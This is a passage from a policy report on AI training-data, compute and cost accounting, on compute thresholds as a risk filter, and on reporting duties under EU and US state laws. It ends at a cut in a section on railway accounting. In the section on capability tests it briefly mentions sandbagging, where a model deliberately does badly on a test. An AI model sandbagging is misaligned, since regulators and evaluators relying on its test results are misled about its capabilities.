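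A developer may face legal costs for training data years after obtaining it. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In September 2025, it agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors. Under US accounting rules, a company records a legal loss once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. Anthropic's accounts for 2021 and 2022 would therefore have shown almost no cost for these books.

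The cost of the settlement is also hard to assign to a particular model, because Anthropic paid for how it had obtained and kept the books, whether or not a given model trained on them. The judge had ruled that training on the books was lawful but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The settlement covered past claims and gave no licence for future training.

Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. The publisher HarperCollins licensed some titles to an AI company for three years at $5,000 each. The same text could therefore cost a developer $5,000, the price of a used copy, or nothing at first and $3,000 later. A data account would need to record how the developer obtained each source and link any later payment to that source.

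### Is compute easier to account for than data or people?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, compares the resources used in AI development and considers compute the most suitable for accounting because it is specialised and physically large. Inspectors can monitor a specialised resource without looking into much unrelated activity, and a physically large one is harder to hide.

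| Resource | Specialised for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |

The ratings are qualitative judgements with brief reasons. Data is rated "somewhat" because smaller AI projects often use similar datasets. This is true of web text but less true of answers that a frontier developer commissions from experts, which may be as specialised as its chips.

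Physical size matters so much here because Baker and colleagues are considering states that might hide a project from foreign inspectors. A regulator that audits a known company has a different problem. Money has almost no physical footprint, yet auditors can check it because most payments leave a record with both the payer and the recipient. People are also fairly easy to account for because they have contracts, payslips and tax records. Licensed data and labelling by outside firms have invoices, but there is usually no outside record of the scraped data, user data and in-house synthetic data that a developer took or used.

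Compute has another advantage that the comparison leaves out. A chip-hour used for one job is not available for another, so an auditor can add up all the jobs and compare the total with the cluster's capacity. A developer can reuse a dataset for any number of models, so its uses have no fixed total and an auditor could not find an unreported one by subtraction. Algorithms have the same problem and lack even a rough unit. In a domestic audit, compute therefore still ranks above data, but people rank higher than in the comparison, and the difference between licensed and scraped data becomes important.

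### What a data account could support

A uniform account could already support a register of data sources. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. If a register had listed the name and version of each dataset, a regulator could have found every model whose developer had declared using LAION-5B. The register could also show which models had generated training data for which others, and help rights holders find out whether a company had used their work. It would need to include older models, because a company that modifies another's model reports only the data it added. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released in the EU before August 2025.

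Exact token counts, including repeated passes over the same data, would help a regulator check compute figures. To compare how much data developers use, the regulator would also need a standard way to count it, such as running one public tokeniser over every developer's text. Images, sound and video would need their own units.

Token counts would make a poor threshold. Model C, a small model the Commission uses as an example, was trained on more than twice as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B but used about a three-hundredth of the compute. A token limit set between the two would apply to the small model but not the large one. It is more sensible to consider dataset size alongside other criteria, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes the Commission can do when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk.

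A regulator could not judge the data's quality or danger from an account of amounts and prices, and would have to examine samples of the data or test the trained model. It could use a record of what the developer removed to decide where to look. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of a model's training data. It was then harder to teach the model that material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The public template covers the removal of illegal content, but much of the text they filtered out was legal.

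## How well do compute and cost identify what needs oversight?

Training compute is easier to count than training data, but the count helps a safety regulator only if compute is related to risk. The argument that it is related is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Because developers can measure compute before they release a model, the argument continues, a regulator can use it as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look.

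*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this case in the most detail, and the Institute for Law & AI article by Pistillo and co-authors reaches much the same conclusion. The main critique is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, which calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Neither side would rely on compute alone, but they disagree about how many dangerous models a compute filter would miss.

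### Does more compute bring more capability?

The best evidence for the first step is the scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used version:

loss = E + A ÷ P^α + B ÷ D^β

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute, with parameters and tokens increased by the same factor, lowers the loss to 1.86, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.81. More compute keeps reducing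 the loss, but each tenfold increase reduces it by less than the one before.

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could hardly do arithmetic, but scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Some researchers think such jumps only reflect all-or-nothing marking, although answers to arithmetic problems are either right or wrong. According to Hooker, coding ability has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have improved erratically. She also notes that many scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models, and that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

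Her most striking examples are small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion and came out about seven months earlier. But Llama was trained on more data, about 15 trillion tokens compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so Llama used about a fifth of the compute with less than a twentieth of the parameters. This is still evidence against compute as a measure of capability, but much weaker evidence than the parameter counts suggest.

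### From capability to a first filter

The link between capability and risk is supported more by argument than by measurement. Heim and Koessler argue that people can misuse a more capable model for more dangerous purposes, and that more people will rely on it, so its failures will do more damage. They admit that more capable models also tend to make fewer mistakes, and that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute corresponds only imperfectly to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk.

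The claim that developers can measure compute before release is the strongest of the four, although there is disagreement about what to include. In 2024, Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for counting only pre-training. First, the scaling laws describe pre-training. Second, later training usually added only about 1%, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Third, later training would be impractical to measure, because the same model is fine-tuned many times, often by other companies building on it. Later training soon grew, however. Erben and colleagues estimate that it took about 20% of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025.

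If these steps hold even roughly, a compute threshold can spare most developers from expensive tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that critics overlook this benefit, and that without a threshold start-ups would have to test models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. This argument supports using a threshold for reporting and testing, but gives much less support to using one to decide which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler would generally base that decision on tests of the model itself.

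### Falling compute needs

Better designs and training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates of a two- to sixfold reduction each year. At those rates, performance that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in somewhere between 15 months and a little over three years.

DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, on several maths and coding tests, yet its training used less than half the compute set by the EU's fixed threshold. Its base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The later training brings R1's total to roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

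Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, so a regulator has time to adjust, and that a developer can't simply use less compute without making its model worse. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, supports part of this. They examined an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small-scale experiments and earlier research, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as compute increases. If that pattern continues, small developers will catch up more slowly than the 22,000-fold estimate implies.

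In Cotra and Denain's fitted trend lines, however, OpenAI's prediction score has improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before. The trend lines don't separate efficiency gains from the effect of extra compute, but a gradual adjustment based on the older trend could fall behind.

It is unclear which way to move the threshold. Lowering it would keep up with gains in capability but bring in more small companies. Leaving it alone would also bring in more models, because developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run to date would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But it would exempt a new model as dangerous as today's leading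 models once the leading models used far more compute.

### Compute used after training

A model can often do better without further training if it has more compute to work on each problem, because it can write out longer reasoning or make many attempts and keep the best. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, with one attempt at each, and 93% with 1,000 attempts at each and a scoring program to choose between them. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues made a much smaller model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its score on the same competition from 50% to 57%.

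Training thresholds don't count compute used for inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that heavy inference might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training, but these figures are illustrative, not measured.

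The best reply is that small improvements soon become expensive for users, because each equal gain in accuracy tends to require multiplying the inference compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues reproduce this pattern in their theory. Heim and Koessler also expected improvements made after pre-training to help large models as well as small ones, without letting a small model skip several generations. They cite 2023 estimates that such methods can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute five to 20 times, and suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future gains.

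Reasoning models have cast doubt on that expectation. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the same competition problems, compared with 74% for o1. OpenAI didn't publish the compute used for either model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from later training and how much from longer thinking. But the comparison shows that performance on one kind of task can improve quickly without a new generation of pre-training.

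A threshold for inference compute would be hard to design, because one user's attempts at a problem use far less compute than a training run. A model with 100 billion parameters that makes 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one five-millionth of 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator would learn more from the compute used for a developer's internal inference, which may include running thousands of copies of a model on research. Company-wide accounts could record that compute separately.

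### Distillation

Distillation can also make a small model highly capable. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. It solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, close to R1's 79.8%. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead of distillation, which took more compute.

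A defender of thresholds can argue that the student was still less capable than its teacher. If training the teacher took enough compute to cross the threshold, the teacher's developer has already had to test a more capable model. This argument works when both developers answer to the same regulator, and the separate report on teacher compute suggested earlier would show the regulator how the two models are connected.

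Counting the compute used to train the teacher model doesn't work when the student's developer has no agreement with the teacher's. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens and the model used 100 billion parameters (both figures invented), generating them would take 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold, so counting it would make almost no difference. The compute that matters was used to train the teacher, and a developer obtaining data this way couldn't report that figure even if the law required it.

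### Access and deployment

The same model can be more or less dangerous depending on its safeguards and on who can use it. Hooker gives the example of two models with equal training compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold applies equally to both. It also does not account for the tools and other models that a company connects to a model, though these can greatly extend what it does.

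Some dangerous models need little compute. In 2022, researchers had MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Executive Order 14110 tried to cover such cases with a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to Hooker, one model soon exceeded that threshold by a factor of six without appearing to pose a distinctly greater risk than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training data.

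Heim and Koessler largely accept this objection. They propose compute thresholds as a first filter for general-purpose models, and doubt that such thresholds suit specialised biological tools. They would address risks from particular uses, such as hiring, through rules on those uses.

Even for those, it matters a great deal who has access to the model. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI models in use and finds that 15 rely on technology that large providers already operate. None was adequate against a capable state running the model itself, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove the controls built into it. One author assigned these ratings and a second person checked only seven, so they are informed judgements, but they still suggest that releasing a model's weights, which lets outsiders run and retrain it, can change the risk more than doubling its compute.

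### What California's advisers concluded

California's governor commissioned a review of these questions after vetoing SB 1047. In the resulting June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's own properties, or its impact. They count training compute as a measure of cost and conclude that thresholds based on cost should not be used alone. Their reasons include the shift of compute towards inference and the difficulty of accounting for distillation and synthetic data. They write that if lawmakers use a compute threshold at all, it may work best as a first screen that takes little effort.

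They say compute may still be the most attractive measure of cost, because monetary cost and dataset size are difficult to calibrate across developers. The accounting method can change a dollar figure substantially, as earlier examples showed, but so can prices, even under a perfect accounting rule. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million at $1.80 per chip-hour. If rental prices rose by 45%, not much more than spot prices have risen since February 2026, the same run would cost $101.5 million and cross a $100 million threshold like the one in SB 1047, although the model would be no more dangerous.

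A dollar threshold works better than a compute threshold for exempting companies that couldn't afford to comply. For that purpose, it makes sense for the threshold to follow prices.

### Regulating models or companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose attaching legal duties to large AI developers instead of to particular models or their uses. These duties could cover a company's security, internal use of AI and research, including work on models it never releases.

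A few weeks earlier, Bommasani and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They advise against general company measures, such as the number of employees, because small companies can build influential models and a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The two positions are compatible if the test is specific to AI. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested that transparency rules might apply to companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with research or capital spending of around $1 billion. A spending test would cover a developer with few staff and huge computing bills, though it might miss one that spends as little as DeepSeek claims to.

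Company-based rules simplify the accounts in one important way, because nobody has to decide which model each piece of work belongs to. In the invented project described earlier, the compute assigned to the model varied threefold depending on the rules for teacher models, synthetic data and discarded branches. A company total would include all of that work. The developer would still need to separate AI development from its other business, which is easy for Anthropic and hard for Google. It would also need rules for subsidiaries, joint projects and rented chips.

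Detailed compute accounts would therefore be more useful for model-based rules, while common definitions of AI spending would be more useful for company-based rules. A test based on total revenue needs little more than the accounts companies already keep.

### Testing models and counting users

Heim and Koessler gave several possible criteria a first-pass rating. These are their own judgements:

| Criterion | Link with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evading it | When it is known |
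|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Before training |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | After training |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Sometimes before release |

Capability tests are a closer measure of danger than compute or cost. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a way for the EU to use them. A regulator would choose a varied set of existing tests, such as science questions, hard maths and programming, and combine the scores into one number. The weights would come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best captures how models differ. Any model that scored above a chosen reference model would count as having high-impact capabilities.

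The method needs upkeep because leading models already score close to the maximum on some of the suggested tests, which therefore can't be used to tell them apart. The proposal calls for an update every six months and includes measures against sandbagging, in which a company or a model deliberately does badly on a test. A score for general ability doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The largest drawback of using the method as a first filter is that a developer learns the result only after training, too late to apply rules about security during the run.

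User numbers capture risks that depend little on how advanced a model is. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. A biased model with 100 million users can do widespread harm even if it is two years behind the most advanced models. But reach doesn't capture the risk from a powerful model that a company uses only internally or that somebody steals before release. A developer also may not know how many people use a model whose weights it has published.

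Hooker proposes combining several measures into an index and examining the top 5% to 10% of models each year. This would reduce dependence on any one measure, but a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on how other models scored. Applying the measures in sequence seems more practical. The regulator can use planned compute to decide which developers must notify it and secure their training runs. It can then use tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and user numbers to bring in widely used models that the compute filter missed.

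### How much would better counting help?

The errors in the compute proxy differ greatly in size, and accounting rules can correct only some of them:

| Source of error | Approximate size | Could uniform accounts remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of estimation method | 1.4-fold on average | Mostly |
| Different counting rules | Threefold in the invented project | Yes |
| Falling compute needs | Two- to sixfold a year | No |
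| Improvements after pre-training | Five- to 20-fold for some methods (2023 estimates) | No, though accounts can record the compute used |
| Safeguards, access and use | No common scale | No |

Common counting rules would remove a threefold difference in how developers count, which is about as large as one year of efficiency gains. This would make thresholds fairer and give researchers consistent figures for measuring how fast compute needs are falling. The regulator could then update the threshold using better evidence.

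Standardised accounting would do little to improve the prediction of risk. Suppose that the correlation is 0.8 at each link from compute to loss, loss to capability and capability to risk, where 1 is a perfect match. If each link is linear and there are no other connections, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. If poor accounts mean that reported compute has a correlation of only 0.9 with true compute, the overall figure falls to 0.46. These correlations are invented, but under the same assumptions even perfect accounts could not raise the overall figure above the limit set by the other three links.

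## What do current laws require developers to report?

Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states use training compute to decide which developers to regulate, despite its weaknesses as a guide to risk. Only the EU requires developers to record this compute and show the figure to officials. None of these laws requires developers to report how much they spent on a model.

The three states are California (SB 53), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act) and Illinois (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315). The table also covers a voluntary accord and two American proposals that never became law.

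| Regime | Who is covered | Figures reported, and to whom | Counting method | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models (10²³ FLOP is one sign); stricter duties above 10²⁵ | Training compute, to the European Commission | Non-binding guidelines | In force; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No compute or spending figure; safety reports to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | Names the stages of training to include | In force since 1 January 2026 |
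| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds as California | No compute or spending figure; safety and ownership filings to a new state office | Follows California | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | No compute or spending figure; safety and ownership filings to the state emergency agency | Names the stages of training to include | Signed; first duties 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
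| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | None known | None known | Voluntary, since 29 September 2026 |
| US Commerce Department proposal | Anyone in the US planning a run above 10²⁶ operations, or with a very large cluster | Planned runs and clusters, to the department every quarter | One rule, on counting a combined multiplication and addition | Never made final |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Yearly compliance statement to the Attorney General | Average cloud prices when training starts | Vetoed in September 2024 |

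### The European Union

The AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The 10²³ figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not from the Act. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Providers must keep technical documentation that includes training compute, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Open-source providers are exempt from this duty unless their model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notification must include evidence that the model meets this threshold. The provider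 can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these requirements since August. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance, test the model if the documents are not enough, and fine a provider for a false or incomplete answer. In principle it could ask for chip logs or invoices. But each request has to state a legal basis and a purpose, so this power is suited to investigating one company and would be an awkward way to collect the same figures from every company each year.

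The EU AI Act gives providers no standing duty to report the cost of training, but the Commission can consider that cost when it classifies models. It can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if training used less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. One criterion is the amount of computation, which an annex to the Act allows the Commission to judge from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training.

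Article 53(5) lets the Commission adopt binding methods for measuring compute and energy, so that providers' documentation is "comparable and verifiable". CSET asked the standards bodies for something similar. The Commission appears not to have used this power yet, and its guidelines let developers choose the method.

### Three states with one threshold

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York and Illinois then adopted much the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

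Coverage under all three laws depends on compute, but none requires developers to disclose their total compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what a developer must publish about a new frontier model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and, normally every three months, send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

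The one-sentence counting rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Act does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or discarded branches. In the hypothetical project used earlier to compare counting rules, the stages that the Act names add up to 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the law would not apply to the developer. It would apply if the unmentioned work were also counted, because the total would then be 17.6 × 10²⁵.

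A developer makes this judgement alone. If it concludes that its model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it does not have to report anything to Illinois, including how it reached that figure. In the EU, a developer just below the 10²⁵ threshold generally still has to document its compute, and the AI Office can request the figure.

The revenue test is easier to apply, but it doesn't measure spending. It covers the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates (companies under common control) in the previous calendar year. A supermarket chain that trained a single frontier model would easily meet the test, while a start-up could spend billions of its investors' money on training, sell nothing, and avoid the heavier duties.

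Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It checks whether the developer has followed the rules on safety frameworks and whether its internal controls work. The law does not list checking the compute total among the auditor's tasks, and a developer that wrongly concludes the law doesn't apply to it would never hire an auditor.

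From 1 January 2027, large developers in Illinois must also file a yearly disclosure statement giving the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, but a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic, which went public in November, would therefore not have to name minority shareholders such as Amazon and Google, even though they sell it much of its compute.

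Each large developer pays the Illinois agency a "pro rata share" of the cost of running the law, but the Act does not specify how to calculate the shares. Suppose the cost is $3 million and there are three developers with revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion (all invented figures). Equal shares would be $1 million each, while shares proportional to revenue would be $1.8 million, $0.9 million and $0.3 million. The agency will have to choose a method before it can bill the developers.

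New York has a similar filing and a similar charge. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. The department already supervises banks and insurers, which file standard financial returns, so uniform accounts should be more familiar to it than to an emergency agency.

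### Putting a price on training compute

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both included a test in dollars. SB 1047 used average cloud prices but left the calculation to the developer's reasonable judgement. It did not specify which cloud companies to include in the average, or whether to use hourly rental prices or three-year contract prices.

A cost of $100 million for 10²⁶ operations is $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If it rents for $2.50 an hour, every 10¹⁸ operations cost $1.74, and training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs $174 million. At that price, any model above the compute threshold would also be above the cost threshold, making the cost test redundant.

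If a newer chip were 2.25 times as fast and rented for the same price, training with 10²⁶ operations would cost only $77 million, and the bill would not have applied until a model reached about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. As computing got cheaper, the dollar test would have raised the effective compute threshold without a vote. The bill would also have raised the $100 million threshold each year with inflation.

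For companies that fine-tuned a model already covered by the bill, the thresholds were 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. This works out to only 33 cents per 10¹⁸ operations, so the dollar threshold would rarely have exempted a company that met the compute threshold.

New York enacted a cost test. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original Act applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run, at average published American cloud prices when training started. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which no American state law does now.

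That Act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company near that threshold would have needed a running total of compute costs across its models, priced by one method. This account would still have been very narrow, leaving out experiments, staff and data. But the amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the whole article and replaced it before it took effect.

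### The lapsed federal route

The United States came closest to regular compute reporting in 2024. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful general-purpose models and from owners of large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. To support national defence, that law lets the president require companies to keep records and file reports, and lets officials inspect their books.

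The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to selected companies in January 2024. On 9 September it proposed making such reporting permanent, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), and the text appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later. Each quarter, a developer would have had to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

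The proposal also covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, the combined peak of about 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that threshold takes 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. No AI law in force in the EU or the three states requires a developer to report the size of its clusters, although an auditor needs that figure to look for unreported jobs.

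The proposal had few counting rules. One note specified that a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, which prevents counts from differing by a factor of two. The proposal also excluded speed gains from sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip some of the arithmetic, which manufacturers use to advertise higher speeds. But it did not specify a number format, and chips run faster with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, 50,000 chips could be enough to reach the cluster threshold.

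The threshold also applied to a "training run", whose definition covered any process by which a model learns from data. So a developer that trained one model in two stages of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each could have argued that neither stage was reportable.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order, which the proposal had cited as part of its legal authority. No final rule followed, and there is no known Federal Register notice formally withdrawing the proposal, so it seems to have lapsed. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, and a later president could use it to seek similar reporting requirements.

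### The accord and the new Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on super intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and accounts of it don't mention any requirement to report compute or spending figures. An auditor might look at compute records, but no common rule would make the companies' records comparable.

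The main change since October is that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take over in January. The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and stop states from imposing new duties on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she has not released the full text.

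The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An auditor would probably want to know how much compute the developer's own models use for research, which Anthropic's accounts combine with training compute. It is not known whether the bill will require developers to report this figure. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but notes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

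For now, states are free to write their own rules. The administration has tried to override those rules with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Political pressure can still stop state bills. Utah's HB 286, which had the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds, died in the state senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

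### What is missing from uniform accounts

No regime in the table requires uniform accounting. The EU comes closest, because it lists what counts as training compute and its officials can demand the resulting figure. But providers report a single total for each model, not broken down into the common categories an official would need to recalculate it under another rule.

None of these laws requires developers to report itemised spending. Investors learned more about Anthropic's costs from its stock market filing than any AI regulator could from the filings these laws require. The laws therefore also lack rules for dividing the cost of a shared cluster, idle chips or research staff among models and customers. SB 1047 avoided the need for such rules by pricing only the compute used to train the model.

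The regular reports required in American states describe risks and ownership rather than compute. In the EU, developers report compute figures after they release a model or when an official requests them. A developer that spent a year on internal research and released nothing might not have to report any figures.

Some of these gaps could be filled without a new law. The Commission could use its power over measurement methods to set a single method for counting compute. The Illinois disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency", which might include a compute total, though a developer could object that the Act's list covers only identity, ownership and contacts. New York's office could try to do the same by making a rule. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier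 model. SB 53 requires it to consider how easily someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered, which is difficult when the threshold is based on an unpublished count.

Spending would be harder to add because the Commission can set methods for measuring compute and energy but not spending, and the only financial measure in the state laws is revenue. A regulator that wanted every developer to report development costs, broken down by the same rules, would almost certainly need new legislation.

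## What did uniform accounts achieve in other regulated industries?

Congress passed a law on uniform accounts for the railways in 1906. American regulators later imposed common accounting rules on electric utilities, telephone companies, defence contractors and hospitals. In all five industries the accounts helped officials set prices or payments, and regulators usually cut the rules back once they stopped using costs for that purpose.

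| Industry | Problem | Main categories | Method for shared costs | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, from 1907 | Disputed rate increases | Investment, operating expenses, income | Traffic measures, such as train-miles | Maximum rates |
| Electricity, from 1937 | Inflated asset values | Generation, transmission, distribution, overheads | Direct assignment where possible; overheads often by wages | Electricity rates |
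| Telephones, current system from 1988 | Monopoly prices and cross-subsidy | Equipment, customer service, corporate costs | Measured use or fixed percentages | Call charges and pole rents |
| Defence, from the 1970s | Contract prices negotiated without competition | Direct costs and pools of indirect costs | Cause or benefit, such as labour hours | Contract prices |
| Hospitals, from 1966 | Paying each hospital its cost of treating Medicare patients | Support departments and patient departments | Physical measures, such as floor area | Medicare payments |

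### Railways

Railway companies angered passengers and shippers by raising their rates at the turn of the century, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Hepburn Act*. The Act let the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) set maximum rates and prescribe uniform accounts. As Gordon explains in *Hepburn Act*, it didn't define a reasonable rate, so the courts kept their own rule that a railway could earn a fair return on the value of its property. In simplified form:

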